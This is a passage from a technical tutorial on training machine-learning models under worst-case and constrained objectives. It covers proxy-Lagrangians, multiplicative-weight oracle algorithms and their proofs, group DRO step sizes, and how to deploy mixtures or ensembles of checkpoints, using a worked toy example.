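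Constraints can also apply to a network's layers instead of datasets. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) require each layer of a transformer to reduce the expected loss by a set fraction relative to the layer before. Each layer has its own multiplier, which takes up almost no memory compared with the network. They found that a 24-layer text classifier trained this way lost accuracy more slowly as noise increased than one trained in the ordinary way.

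A set of fixed limits may be impossible to meet, whereas the shared bound t can always be made large enough to satisfy its constraints. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which sets a separate limit on the loss at each step of a forecast, notes this problem and relaxes the limits when necessary.

### Using error rates

Practitioners often care more about error rates than cross-entropy. But a tiny change in θ usually changes none of a classifier's predictions, so the error rate has zero gradient almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot minimise it.

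The usual answer is to train on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead, but this can put the weight on the wrong dataset. Suppose a model has a cross-entropy of 0.5 and an error rate of 4% on noisy images, and a cross-entropy of 0.3 and an error rate of 8% on images with changed backgrounds. This can happen if the model is unsure of many correct answers on the noisy images. Training on the worst cross-entropy would then concentrate on the noisy images, even though the model makes more errors on the images with changed backgrounds.

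Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the model's update needs a gradient of the losses. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to a multiplier is the value of its constraint, which the trainer can compute without differentiation. They therefore update the model using smooth stand-ins for the original functions, which they call proxies, and update the multipliers using the original functions themselves.

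Their general problem is to minimise an objective g_0(θ) subject to g_i(θ) ≤ 0 for each i. Each constraint has a smooth proxy h_i(θ) that is never smaller than g_i(θ). With non-negative multipliers λ_0 to λ_m that sum to one, training alternates between two aims:

- changing θ to lower λ_0 g_0(θ) + λ_1 h_1(θ) + … + λ_m h_m(θ)
- changing the multipliers to raise λ_1 g_1(θ) + … + λ_m g_m(θ)

Cotter and colleagues call this pair of functions the proxy-Lagrangian. If the model violates a constraint, the second step moves weight from the objective to that constraint. If the model satisfies every constraint by a margin, the weight moves back to the objective. They point out that the same idea works for minimax problems. In the example above, the error rates would determine the weights, and gradient descent would minimise the weighted cross-entropy.

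The method has a guarantee for a mixture of the models saved during training. If neither the model updates nor the multiplier updates could have done much better over the whole run, the mixture nearly satisfies the original constraints on average. The condition on the multipliers is stricter than usual, requiring that consistently moving weight from one constraint to another would not have gained much. The guarantee for the objective is weaker, because it compares the mixture only with models that satisfy the stricter proxy constraints. It is therefore no better than the guarantee from using proxies throughout, although the original constraints leave more room for a good solution.

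They tested the difference on census data, where a linear model had to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraints concerned the share of actual high earners that the model identified. In each of four groups (women, men, black people and white people), this share had to be at least 95% of the share in the whole population. The results on test data were as follows:

| Training method | Error rate | Women | Black people |
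|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Proxies for both updates | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxies for the model's update only | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The figures for men and white people were at least 99% in all three cases. Using proxies for both updates overshot the target and increased the error rate by 1.3 percentage points. Using them only for the model's update got very close to the target with no measurable loss of accuracy. This approach reached 95.0% for both groups on the training data, and the small shortfall on test data shows that even the right constraint may not hold exactly on new examples.

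Some measures combine several rates in a non-convex way, such as the geometric mean of the accuracies on positive and negative examples. Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, give each rate its own auxiliary variable. The non-convex function then applies only to these variables, and the network only has to keep each rate below its variable. They too use smooth stand-ins only when updating the network. For sufficiently wide two-layer networks, they prove that gradient training comes close to satisfying the constraints and reaching the best objective value. This improves on assuming a procedure that can find near-optimal networks, but the proof doesn't cover the deep networks that most people use.

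### Three meanings of "slack"

Papers on constrained training use similar notation for three different problems:

| Type of slack | Constraint | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| One shared bound | L_i(θ) ≤ t | t |
| One bound per example | Loss on the example under every allowed change ≤ its own bound | The average of the bounds |
| Priced relaxations | L_i(θ) ≤ c_i + u_i | A main loss plus a price for the relaxations u_i |

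Minimising a shared bound on the losses gives the minimax problem. The same method works for quantities other than losses on datasets. For example, in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) combine several pretrained image generators by minimising a shared bound on the new model's distance from each of them.

Robey and colleagues rewrite adversarial training using one bound per example. The earlier proof of equivalence applies to each example separately. The multipliers are again weights, but they now form a separate distribution over the possible changes to each image. For a slightly restricted version of the problem, the best distribution puts more weight on changes with higher losses and none on changes whose loss is below a cut-off. Training can therefore sample from many damaging changes instead of finding the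 single worst one.

The two kinds of bound can give quite different values. Suppose there are two images and two corruptions. The first image has a loss of 0.1 with noise and 0.9 with a changed background, and the second has 0.9 with noise and 0.1 with a changed background. The average loss is 0.5 for each corruption, so the smallest shared bound is 0.5. If each image has its own bound, the smallest possible bound is 0.9 for both images, so the average of the bounds is 0.9. The average of the separate maxima is never lower than the maximum of the averages. Adversarial training is therefore more cautious than necessary if we only care about the model's average loss on each dataset.

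*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) deals with limits that are too strict by letting each limit c_i rise by an amount u_i ≥ 0 and adding a penalty for these increases to the objective. Each limit's multiplier is the rate at which the main loss would fall as the limit rises, and at the best relaxation it equals the rate at which the penalty would grow. Difficult constraints have larger multipliers and so get more relaxation. The exact theory assumes that the lowest achievable loss is a convex function of the relaxations. The practical algorithm adjusts the parameters, multipliers and relaxations in turn.

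In the toy case with the limit of 0.26 on L_1, the limit's multiplier was 1.5. If the penalty for exceeding the limit is 1.25 per unit, it is worth relaxing the limit until the multiplier falls to 1.25. This happens at θ = 4/9, where L_1 is about 0.298 and the worst-case loss has fallen from 0.46 to about 0.409. If the penalty is above 1.5 per unit, the limit stays at 0.26. *Resilient Constrained Learning* points out that a penalty proportional to the violation is the same as adding a fixed multiple of the loss to the objective, as long as the loss is not below its limit.

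We can also combine relaxations with the shared bound by requiring L_i(θ) ≤ t + u_i, with u_i ≥ 0, and minimising t plus the penalty (u_1 + … + u_m)/k. The terms in u_i in the Lagrangian are then (1/k − λ_i)u_i, which can go to minus infinity unless λ_i is at most 1/k. The penalty therefore caps every weight at 1/k. The largest weighted sum under this cap puts weight 1/k on each of the k highest losses, which gives their average. With k = 2, the cap stops w_3 from rising to 0.75, which is why k = 2 gave θ = 1/2 earlier even with a constant of 0.6 in L_3.

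*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same connection between linear penalties on slack and capped multipliers when the constraints apply to almost every possible example. Without a cap, the multipliers can be very large on rare examples that a finite training set is likely to miss, and the trained model may generalise badly. In practice, the remedy is to clip the multipliers at a maximum value.

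If relaxing the constraints is instead penalised by (β/2)(u_1² + … + u_m²), the best relaxation is u_i = λ_i/β, and the dual problem gains a penalty of (λ_1² + … + λ_m²)/(2β), which favours even weights. Wang and colleagues add an equivalent penalty, apart from a constant, to their weighted problem to stop all the weight from jumping to one dataset. So smoothing the weights also relaxes the constraints, and t is no longer the worst-case loss.

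In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) fine-tune language models with a limit for each sample and a quadratic penalty for exceeding it. For instance, they require a model to refuse every harmful prompt with at least a set probability, but allow penalised exceptions. Because the duality argument can fail for neural networks, they also replace the linear terms in the Lagrangian with quadratic ones. This reduced the largest violations on three small fine-tuning tasks while mostly preserving performance. When a constraint must hold over a continuous range of inputs, there are too many slack values to store separately, so *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) trains a second network to produce them.

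### When the rewriting makes no difference

For m differentiable losses and no other constraints, the slack variable changes almost nothing in practice. Eliminating t recovers the weighted minimax problem. One can instead keep t and update it by gradient descent together with θ. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to λ_i is L_i(θ) − t, so gradient ascent on the multipliers raises those for losses above t and lowers those for losses below it.

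Updating the weights directly has the same effect. One common method multiplies each weight by exp(ηL_i(θ)), where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. Subtracting t from every loss would multiply all the weights by the same factor, exp(−ηt), which the rescaling removes. Keeping t as a separate variable therefore only adds a second step size to tune and means the multipliers may not sum to exactly one during training.

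Cotter and colleagues used the slack form for the corrupted-digit task that Chen, Lucier and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. They found similar improvements over training on the pooled data, but their error rates were slightly higher than in the original work.

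## Training by alternating between the model and the weights

With or without the slack variable, training alternates between updating the model to lower the weighted loss under the current weights and moving weight towards the losses that remain high. Chen and colleagues treat this as a repeated game. In each round, one player chooses the weights, aiming to make the weighted loss high, and the other responds with a model, aiming to make it low.

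The algorithm uses a training oracle, a procedure assumed to return a model with close to the lowest possible weighted loss for any set of weights. The oracle is α-approximate if this loss is never more than α times the minimum, so α = 1 means perfect training. In practice, ordinary neural-network training serves as the oracle.

### The algorithm and one update by hand

The trainer chooses a number of rounds T and a step size η, and starts with running totals S_1 to S_m equal to zero. Each round has three steps:

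1. Set each weight to w_i = exp(ηS_i) / (exp(ηS_1) + … + exp(ηS_m)).
2. Call the oracle with these weights and save the model it returns.
3. Measure the model's loss on every dataset and add L_i to S_i.

The output is a mixture that uses each of the T saved models with probability 1/T. The rule for the weights, known as "multiplicative weights", is the multiplicative update from the previous section written with running totals.

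In the toy case, the best response to any weights is θ = w_3, so we can follow the algorithm by hand. Take η = 1. In the first round all the weights are 1/3, so θ = 1/3 and the losses are 0.211, 0.211 and 0.544. Their exponentials are 1.235, 1.235 and 1.724, which sum to 4.194. Dividing by the sum gives new weights of 0.2945, 0.2945 and 0.411, so the next model is θ = 0.411.

| Round | w_3 and θ | L_1 and L_2 | L_3 |
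|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.211 | 0.544 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.269 | 0.447 |
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.307 | 0.397 |
| 4 | 0.477 | 0.328 | 0.373 |

The model approaches the minimax solution, θ = 1/2, and its distance from that solution roughly halves each round. Near the solution, each round multiplies the distance by about 1 − η/2. The weights overshoot but still converge when η is between 2 and 4, and they don't converge when η is above 4.

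### Why the mixture approaches the optimum

Let V be the lowest worst-case loss of any single model, which is 0.35 in the toy case. The theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes that every loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the oracle is α-approximate. It states that on every dataset, a model drawn from the mixture has an expected loss of at most

αV + √(2 ln m / T).

The proof has two parts. The first bounds the regret of the player who chooses the weights. This regret is the average difference per round between the reward from always choosing the best single dataset and the reward the player received with the changing weights.

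Let p_s be the weighted loss in round s, and let Z = exp(ηS_1) + … + exp(ηS_m). Z starts at m. Round s multiplies Z by w_1 exp(ηL_1) + … + w_m exp(ηL_m), where the weights are those of that round and the losses are those of the model it produced. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for averages of exponentials, says that for losses between 0 and 1 this factor is at most exp(ηp_s + η²/8). After T rounds, therefore,

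Z ≤ m · exp(η(p_1 + … + p_T) + Tη²/8).

But Z is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least exp(ηS_i) for every i. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

S_i/T ≤ (p_1 + … + p_T)/T + ln m/(ηT) + η/8.

The last two terms bound the regret. Qian and colleagues use a bound of the same form in their own analysis.

The second part uses the oracle. As shown for the dual problem, the lowest possible weighted sum is at most V for any weights, so the oracle's model has p_s ≤ αV in every round. Substituting this gives

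S_i/T ≤ αV + ln m/(ηT) + η/8.

The left-hand side is the mixture's expected loss on dataset i. With η = √(2 ln m / T), the last two terms add up to five-eighths of √(2 ln m / T), which proves the theorem. ∎

The proof does not require the losses to be convex in θ, because it assumes an oracle that handles the training. It also shows that p_s is at most α times the value of the dual problem. When the dual value and V differ, the mixture can therefore do better than any single model.

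The model responds to weights that the other player has already fixed, so the regret bound has to hold against an opponent who knows those weights. Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, point out that some randomised methods lose their guarantee in this situation. The algorithm above keeps its guarantee because the oracle receives the whole set of weights.

Suppose the trainer instead drew one dataset according to the weights and trained a model fully on it. In the toy case, every model would be θ = 0 or θ = 1. An even mixture of the two has a loss of 0.6 on each dataset, well above 0.35. Pokutta and Xu's counterexample is a maximisation problem in which every round appears to meet a target of 1, but the averaged answer has a worst-case value of −1/5 or lower, although 0 is attainable.

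### Step size and number of rounds

Chen and colleagues state the theorem with a smaller step size, η = √(ln m / (2T)). For four corruptions, m = 4, this gives:

| Rounds T | η | Error term √(2 ln m / T) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.118 | 0.235 |
| 500 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| 5,000 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 27,700 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The proof takes its regret bound from the literature, and with this η the bound does not quite hold. For T = 50, the argument above gives a bound of 0.250 instead of 0.235. The regret itself can exceed 0.235, since it would be about 0.242 if the first loss were 1 and the other three were 0 in every round. An oracle might never produce that sequence, so it doesn't disprove the theorem for this η, but the proof needs a larger step size. Doubling η to 0.235 lowers the bound to 0.147. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln m / T), or 0.47, which halves the stated error term to 0.118.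 Reaching an error of 0.01 then takes about 6,900 rounds.

Even 6,900 full training runs are impractical for most networks. But the bound covers the least favourable sequence of losses, and real problems can need far fewer runs. In the toy case, 50 rounds with η = 1 give a mixture with a worst-case loss of about 0.358, which is 0.008 above the optimum. With the theorem's step size, the loss after 50 rounds would be about 0.42, because the models take longer to improve and the early ones stay in the mixture. It therefore makes sense to start with the formula's value of η and try larger ones.

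The number of training rounds depends much less on the number of corruptions than on the target error. Going from 4 to 100 corruptions multiplies the rounds by 3.3 for the same error, while halving the error multiplies them by four.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that is better when the optimum is low. For step sizes up to 1, the expected loss on every dataset is at most

α(1 + η)V + ln m/(ηT).

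If V = 0.05, α = 1 and m = 4, then η = 0.1 and about 2,800 rounds are enough for an error of 0.01.

Newer oracle methods still need many oracle calls. *A Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Oracle-Based Robust Optimization* (Besancon and Kurtz, 2024) computes the weights from the current average solution, with a quadratic penalty that makes them change smoothly. It gives the new solution in round s a share of 2/(s + 1) in the average, so later solutions count for more. The method assumes linear objectives over a convex set, and mixtures of models fit this setting if we describe each mixture by its m expected losses and assume a perfect oracle. Its bound on oracle calls grows as 1/ε² for an error of ε. With four losses between 0 and 1, the bound is 320,000 calls for an error of 0.01, so the older algorithm has the better guarantee here. The method did beat its competitors on high-dimensional problems,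 but those had large sets of possible objectives rather than four corruptions.

### What the assumptions require

Cross-entropy can exceed 1. A ten-class classifier that guesses uniformly has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and a confident mistake gives a much higher loss. Chen and colleagues trained on cross-entropy and report some mean losses above 1, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their experiments.

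If the losses lie between 0 and B, dividing them by B makes the theorem apply, but the error term in the original units is then B times as large. If predicted probabilities are kept at or above 0.001, B is 6.9, and the error term for m = 4 and T = 50 becomes 1.6, which is too large to be useful.

A more careful version of the proof helps. As noted earlier, a shift common to all m losses leaves the weights unchanged, so only the spread between them matters. If the highest and lowest losses of a single model never differ by more than R, the regret is at most

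ln m/(ηT) + ηR²/8.

Suppose the losses range from 1.0 to 1.4 in one round and are closer together in every other round. Then R = 0.4, and with the best step size the error term after 50 rounds is only 0.047. The trainer can measure R during a trial run and set η in proportion to 1/R.

Running more rounds cannot make up for a poor oracle. With V = 0.35 and α = 1.1, the guarantee never drops below 0.385. Qian and colleagues object that a near-optimal oracle is unrealistic for most non-convex problems, and that even one call takes a lot of computation on a large dataset. In the digit experiments of Chen and colleagues, each call trained on 500 mini-batches (small random samples) of 100 images, slightly less than one pass through the 55,000 training images. It is impossible to know how close α was to 1 in those experiments.

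However, comparing the new model with saved ones can show that α is too high. The trainer has already measured every saved model's m losses, so computing their weighted sums under the new weights takes almost no time. If an older model has a weighted loss of 0.40 and the new one has 0.44, then α is at least 1.1 in this round. The trainer can then reuse the older model or train the new one for longer.

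For excess losses, the oracle's error is better described as an amount than as a ratio, because subtracting the reference losses can bring V close to zero, where even a tiny error is a large multiple of the optimum. If the oracle is always within ρ of the minimum, the guarantee becomes V + ρ plus the same regret terms, and subtracting the reference losses leaves ρ unchanged. Chen and colleagues note that their results extend to additive errors like this.

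### Sampling the corruptions

An oracle call has to minimise a weighted sum of losses, and Chen and colleagues do this in two ways. Their Hybrid Method randomly picks one corruption for each image, using the weights as probabilities, and trains the network on the resulting mixture with an ordinary loss. Their Composite Method applies all m corruptions to every image and trains on the weighted sum of the m losses. Both methods have the same expected gradient, but for the same number of clean images, the Composite Method has less sampling noise and takes m times as many passes through the network. The Composite Method also gave better results in their experiments, though the two methods were not given equal computation.

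For the same amount of computation, the best choice depends on the weights. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the Composite Method uses three-quarters of its computation on losses that together make up 30% of the total weight. A third option is to split each batch in proportion to the weights, so a batch of 100 contains 70 images from the first dataset and 10 from each of the others. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) derives the noise of this scheme and compares it with three alternatives.

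The table compares five schemes in the same way, for these weights and four large datasets of equal size. Each scheme uses M independently drawn images per batch. The noise comes from the variation between images in the same dataset, with variance v² per image, and from the random choice of dataset.

| How the trainer forms a batch | Variance from images | Variance from the choice of dataset |
|---|---|---|
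| Split the batch in proportion to the weights | v²/M | None |
| Draw a dataset for each image according to the weights | v²/M | Falls as 1/M |
| Draw one dataset for the whole batch according to the weights | v²/M | Does not fall with M |
| Take M/4 images from each dataset and weight the losses | 2.08 v²/M | None |
| Draw images uniformly and weight the losses | 2.08 v²/M | Falls as 1/M |

Drawing one dataset per batch is particularly bad for a minimax problem. At the toy solution, θ = 1/2, the gradients are 1, 1 and −1, and they cancel under the best weights. But a batch from a single dataset gives a full-size step in one direction or the other, however many images it contains. On a digit dataset with one rare class, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues estimated that splitting the batch reduced the sampling variance about 100-fold compared with two methods that draw one group at a time.

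The scheme was developed for differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise to protect individual records. The reported accuracy results therefore combine the effects of sampling and clipping. But the formulas for sampling variance leave out clipping and apply equally to ordinary training.

When batches are split by weight, a dataset with a weight of 0.002 supplies no images to most batches, so its measured loss can be badly out of date. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues avoid this by updating the weights only every k steps, using a separate sample from every group. The trainer should also round each dataset's number of images at random, so that a dataset whose share is 0.2 images per batch gets one image every five batches on average.

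### Updating the weights during a single training run

Calling an oracle T times is too expensive for large networks, so most practitioners update the model and the weights together in one run. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the best-known version, the group DRO algorithm. In its simplest form, each step does the following:

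1. Draw a dataset i uniformly at random and an example from it.
2. Multiply w_i by exp(η_w × the example's loss), then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Move θ against the gradient of the example's loss, by the model's learning rate times w_i.

Suppose four datasets have equal weights, η_w is 0.01 and the drawn example has a loss of 2.3. The drawn dataset's weight is multiplied by 1.023 and becomes 0.254 after rescaling, while the others fall to 0.249. A single unrepresentative example therefore changes the weights only slightly. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use mini-batches and momentum, and the running time of their training is within 5% of that of ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

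Sampling a dataset at random is safe here, although it wasn't in the earlier example of full training on a drawn dataset. The model takes only a small step each time, and the expected direction of that step is the gradient of the weighted loss. The datasets have to come up equally often, because if one appeared twice as often as the others, its weight would also increase twice as often and its loss would count for more than it should.

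An earlier algorithm put all the emphasis on the group with the highest average loss at the time. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and they think updating the weights gradually is important for stability. When two datasets have almost equal losses, a small measurement error can change which one gets all the emphasis, and therefore the direction of training.

For bounded convex losses, the bound on the error of the averaged parameters falls as 1/√T, where T now counts single steps. The bound also grows by a factor of m because each step uses only one of the m losses. Doubling the number of datasets can therefore require slightly more than four times as many steps, whereas the oracle algorithm needs only a few more rounds.

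Qian and colleagues avoid this factor by taking a mini-batch from every dataset at each step. They update the model with the weighted gradient, then multiply each dataset's weight by the exponential of that dataset's measured loss. Each step uses m mini-batches but updates all the weights with new measurements, and smaller mini-batches can keep the computation per step the same. This is probably the simplest good choice for a handful of corruptions.

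The analysis also gives some guidance on step sizes for training over T steps. For convex losses, both step sizes should shrink as 1/√T. For non-convex losses, it sets the model's step size in proportion to T^(−1/3) and the weights' step size in proportion to T^(−2/3). Over a million steps these factors are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the weights should move much more slowly than the model. This lets the model adapt before the problem changes. Convergence is slow, however, because the bound on the average squared gradient falls as T^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps. A penalty that keeps the weights near uniform improves this rate to almost 1/√T.

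Recent theoretical work by Khan and Xu (2026), *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, reduces the computation further. Their method calculates an accurate gradient from time to time, and in between updates it by comparing the gradients of the current and previous models on small batches. Since both gradients are calculated on the same images, much of the sampling noise cancels. The method also pulls the model towards a slowly moving copy of itself, which damps oscillation.

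The gain depends on whether the problem is linear in the weights. If it is, as in the plain minimax problem, reaching a gradient of size ε with N training examples takes on the order of √N/ε⁴ example gradients, which matches a 2025 result in their comparison. Adding a quadratic penalty on the weights reduces this to √N/ε². For N = 220,000 and ε = 0.01, these are about 47 billion and 4.7 million, ignoring unknown constants. The penalty therefore matters more than the new algorithm. Like the guarantee of Qian and colleagues, these results only cover reaching a point where the gradients are small.

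### Gradient steps on the multipliers

The Lagrangian suggests an additive update for the weights. The trainer adds η times each loss to the corresponding weight, then moves to the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to one. In the first round of the toy case with η = 1, this gives weights of 0.222, 0.222 and 0.556, while the multiplicative update gave 0.2945, 0.2945 and 0.411, so values of η are not comparable between the two methods.

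Cotter and colleagues analyse additive updates with a training oracle whose error is at most ρ. If the multipliers sum to at most a cap C and the gradient with respect to them has length at most G, the total error is at most

ρ + CG√(2/T).

In the minimax problem, C is 1 and G can be as large as √m. After 50 rounds, the second term is 0.4 with four losses and 2 with a hundred. The corresponding terms in the theorem of Chen and colleagues are 0.235 and 0.43, so multiplicative updates are better when m is large.

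Additive updates recover faster when a dataset that was easy becomes hard, because they can set a weight to zero and raise it again in the next round. With multiplicative updates, a weight never reaches zero, but a very small one takes a long time to grow. If a weight has fallen to one millionth and its dataset now has a loss 0.5 above the others, the weight takes about 230 rounds to become substantial again at a step size of 0.118. Setting a minimum weight prevents this delay.

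For additional limits, such as the earlier cap on L_1, the multiplier can exceed one, and additive updates are the natural choice. The trainer must then choose C. In the bound of Cotter and colleagues, the violation of the limit is at most the total error divided by the difference between C and the average multiplier. The multiplier in the toy case was 1.5, so C = 1.6 would allow a violation of ten times the error. A very large C doesn't help much either, because the error grows in proportion to C.

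### Reading the weight history

When training has settled, the weights stop drifting. Datasets with substantial weight then have about the same loss, and datasets with almost no weight have lower or equal losses. Chen and colleagues saw their weights move from uniform to a stable distribution, after which further rounds brought little improvement.

A tiny step size η also keeps the weights nearly flat, so flat weights alone don't show that training has converged. In the toy case with η = 0.01, w_3 rises by less than 0.001 per round, from 0.333 to about 0.367 after 50 rounds. L_3 is still 0.50 at that point, while the other losses are 0.235. When the losses are this unequal and the weights barely move, η is too small.

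A step size that is too large causes swings that do not shrink. With η = 6, the toy weights soon alternate between w_3 = 0.07 and w_3 = 0.93. The models alternate with them, and each has a loss of about 0.96 on some dataset. The average losses are misleading because they are almost the same on all three datasets, at about 0.53, but far above the optimum of 0.35.

The measured regret detects this problem. The trainer subtracts the average weighted loss over all rounds from the largest of the average losses S_i/T. Here the average weighted loss is about 0.17, so the regret is 0.37. With a perfect oracle, the average weighted loss can't exceed V, so the regret also bounds how far the mixture can be above the optimum. For a single training run, it is better to calculate the regret over a recent window, since the early models were poor. This shows whether the weights are keeping up with the losses,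 but not whether the model is near its minimum.

With non-convex losses, the models can keep changing even with a suitable step size. Cotter and colleagues give an example in which the best model for any multipliers is at a corner of a rectangle, and every corner violates a constraint, so no model and set of multipliers can be best responses to each other.

In a simpler case with two datasets, one model has losses of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other has losses of 0.9 and 0.1. With η = 0.118, the weight on the first dataset alternates between 0.5 and 0.476, and the oracle returns the two models in turn. The regret is about 0.01, so the mixture has converged, with a loss of 0.5 on both datasets, but each model alone has a worst-case loss of 0.9.

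Halving η helps tell these cases apart. If the swings die out and the regret drops, the step size was too large. If the weights swing about half as far but the models still alternate, the problem is probably non-convexity, and a smaller step size won't produce a single good model.

Two other patterns are less worrying. Small irregular movements usually come from sampling noise, and larger batches or less frequent weight updates should reduce them. Weight can also shift back and forth indefinitely between near-duplicate datasets. In the toy case, only w_1 + w_2 affects the model, so the trainer should plot the total weight on similar corruptions before concluding that training is unstable.

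## Deploying a mixture, an ensemble or a single model

Oracle training returns T models, and its guarantee covers a mixture that draws one of them at random for each prediction. Most people would rather deploy a single model that always gives the same answer to the same input. They can do this and keep the guarantee if the losses are convex, but with neural networks they may have to either give up the guarantee or use more computing time.

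### Why the guarantee needs a mixture

Suppose training can produce only two models. Model A has losses of 0.1 and 0.5 on two datasets, and model B has losses of 0.5 and 0.1. Each has a worst-case loss of 0.5. A mixture that uses each model half the time has an expected loss of 0.3 on both datasets.

As in the alternating example from the previous section, the two players in the training game cannot settle on one model and one set of weights here. They settle only at a mixed equilibrium, where one player mixes A and B evenly, the other sets equal weights, and neither can gain by changing. If the losses were convex in θ, the parameters halfway between A and B would give a single model with losses of at most 0.3, so the mixture would be unnecessary.

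In the rectangle example from Cotter and colleagues, the solution doesn't settle because the objective is strictly concave, meaning it curves downwards in every direction. Three linear constraints limit feasible solutions to a triangle inside the rectangle. Adding multiples of these constraints to the objective doesn't change its curvature, so the Lagrangian is always lowest at a corner of the rectangle, outside the triangle. Raising the multiplier of the violated constraint eventually only moves the solution to another corner.

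In a one-dimensional version, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the problem is to minimise −θ² subject to θ ≤ 1/2 and −θ ≤ 1/2. The best permitted values are θ = 1/2 and θ = −1/2, where the objective is −1/4. For any multipliers, the Lagrangian is lowest at θ = 1 or θ = −1, and each of these breaks a constraint. An even mixture of 1 and −1 satisfies both constraints on average and has an objective of −1, much lower than the best permitted single solution, but every θ drawn from it breaks one of the constraints.

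Chen and colleagues show that their algorithm competes with both the best mixture and the best single model. An oracle for single models is also an oracle for mixtures, because no mixture can have a lower weighted loss than the best model in it. For A and B, the error bound therefore starts from 0.3 instead of 0.5.

The guarantee applies to the average over many draws. If a team draws one model and deploys it permanently, its users get a loss of 0.5 on one of the datasets. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives a more extreme example with m inputs and m models. Model i is wrong only on input i, and dataset i consists entirely of copies of input i. An even mixture of the models has an expected error rate of 1/m on every dataset, but each model on its own has an error rate of 100% on one of them.

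### Averaging the outputs

An ensemble runs all the models and averages their predictions. It keeps the mixture's guarantee if the loss is convex in the prediction, as cross-entropy and squared error are. The loss need not be convex in the network's parameters.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. Let h_s(x) be the prediction of model s on input x, let p_s be its probability in the mixture, and let ℓ be the loss on one example with correct answer y. Then

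ℓ(p_1 h_1(x) + … + p_T h_T(x), y) ≤ p_1 ℓ(h_1(x), y) + … + p_T ℓ(h_T(x), y).

Taking the mean over the examples in dataset i gives the ensemble's loss on the left and the mixture's expected loss on the right. This holds for every dataset, so the ensemble's worst-case loss is at most the mixture's worst-case expected loss. ∎

The ensemble of A and B therefore has a loss of at most 0.3 on both datasets. Its loss can be lower than this when the models disagree about individual images. Suppose one model assigns the correct digit a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.3. Their cross-entropy losses are 0.105 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.655. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.6, which has a loss of 0.511. The corrupted-digit experiments in the next section show large gains of this kind.

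Averaging the *parameters* of neural networks has no such guarantee. Reordering the hidden units of a network, along with their connections, leaves its predictions unchanged. But averaging the original parameters with the reordered ones generally gives a network that makes different predictions and may be useless.

The proof also fails for error rates, because the number of mistakes is not a convex function of the prediction. Suppose five models vote on each noisy image. On half of the images three models make the same mistake, and on the other half all five are right. A randomly drawn model is wrong 30% of the time, but the majority vote is wrong 50% of the time. The vote can only be wrong when at least half the models are, so its error rate is at most twice the mixture's.

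### Finding a small mixture with a linear programme

Fifty networks are a lot to store, let alone run for every image. Cotter and colleagues reduce the number by choosing new probabilities for the saved models, or checkpoints. The trainer measures every loss of every checkpoint θ_1 to θ_T and solves

minimise t over p_1, …, p_T and t, subject to
p_1 L_i(θ_1) + … + p_T L_i(θ_T) ≤ t for i = 1, …, m,
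with p_s ≥ 0 for every s and p_1 + … + p_T = 1.

This is the slack-variable problem with the models fixed and their probabilities unknown. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard software solves it almost instantly for a few hundred checkpoints. The original mixture, which gives each model probability 1/T, is one of the permitted choices, so the new mixture's worst-case loss is no higher on the data used to measure the losses.

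For example, add a third checkpoint, C, to A and B:

| Choice | Loss on dataset 1 | Loss on dataset 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Each with probability 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B with probability 0.2, C with probability 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The last row is the optimal solution. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on the datasets, the weighted losses of A, B and C are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.26, so no mixture of the three can have a worst-case expected loss below 0.26.

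The solution needs at most m models. The problem has T + 1 unknowns, and it has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region, where at least T + 1 constraints hold with equality. One of these requires the probabilities to sum to one, and at most m limit the losses. The others, at least T − m of them, have the form p_s ≥ 0, so at least T − m of the probabilities are zero.

Cotter and colleagues state a limit of m + 1 models because their general problem has a separate objective in place of t. That leaves only T unknowns, so the same counting argument allows one more model. The minimax problem needs at most m. Their proof shows that only constraints that hold with equality add to the number of models needed, so a mixture whose highest loss occurs on a single dataset needs only one model. In their experiments, the linear programme kept three of 100 checkpoints on the census data and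 one on the corrupted digits.

The checkpoints in the solution can also form an ensemble that averages their predictions, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. Cotter and colleagues suggest this as a heuristic for people who can't accept random predictions. For cross-entropy, Jensen's inequality guarantees that, on every dataset, the ensemble's loss is no higher than that of the mixture. With four corruptions, the ensemble requires running at most four networks.

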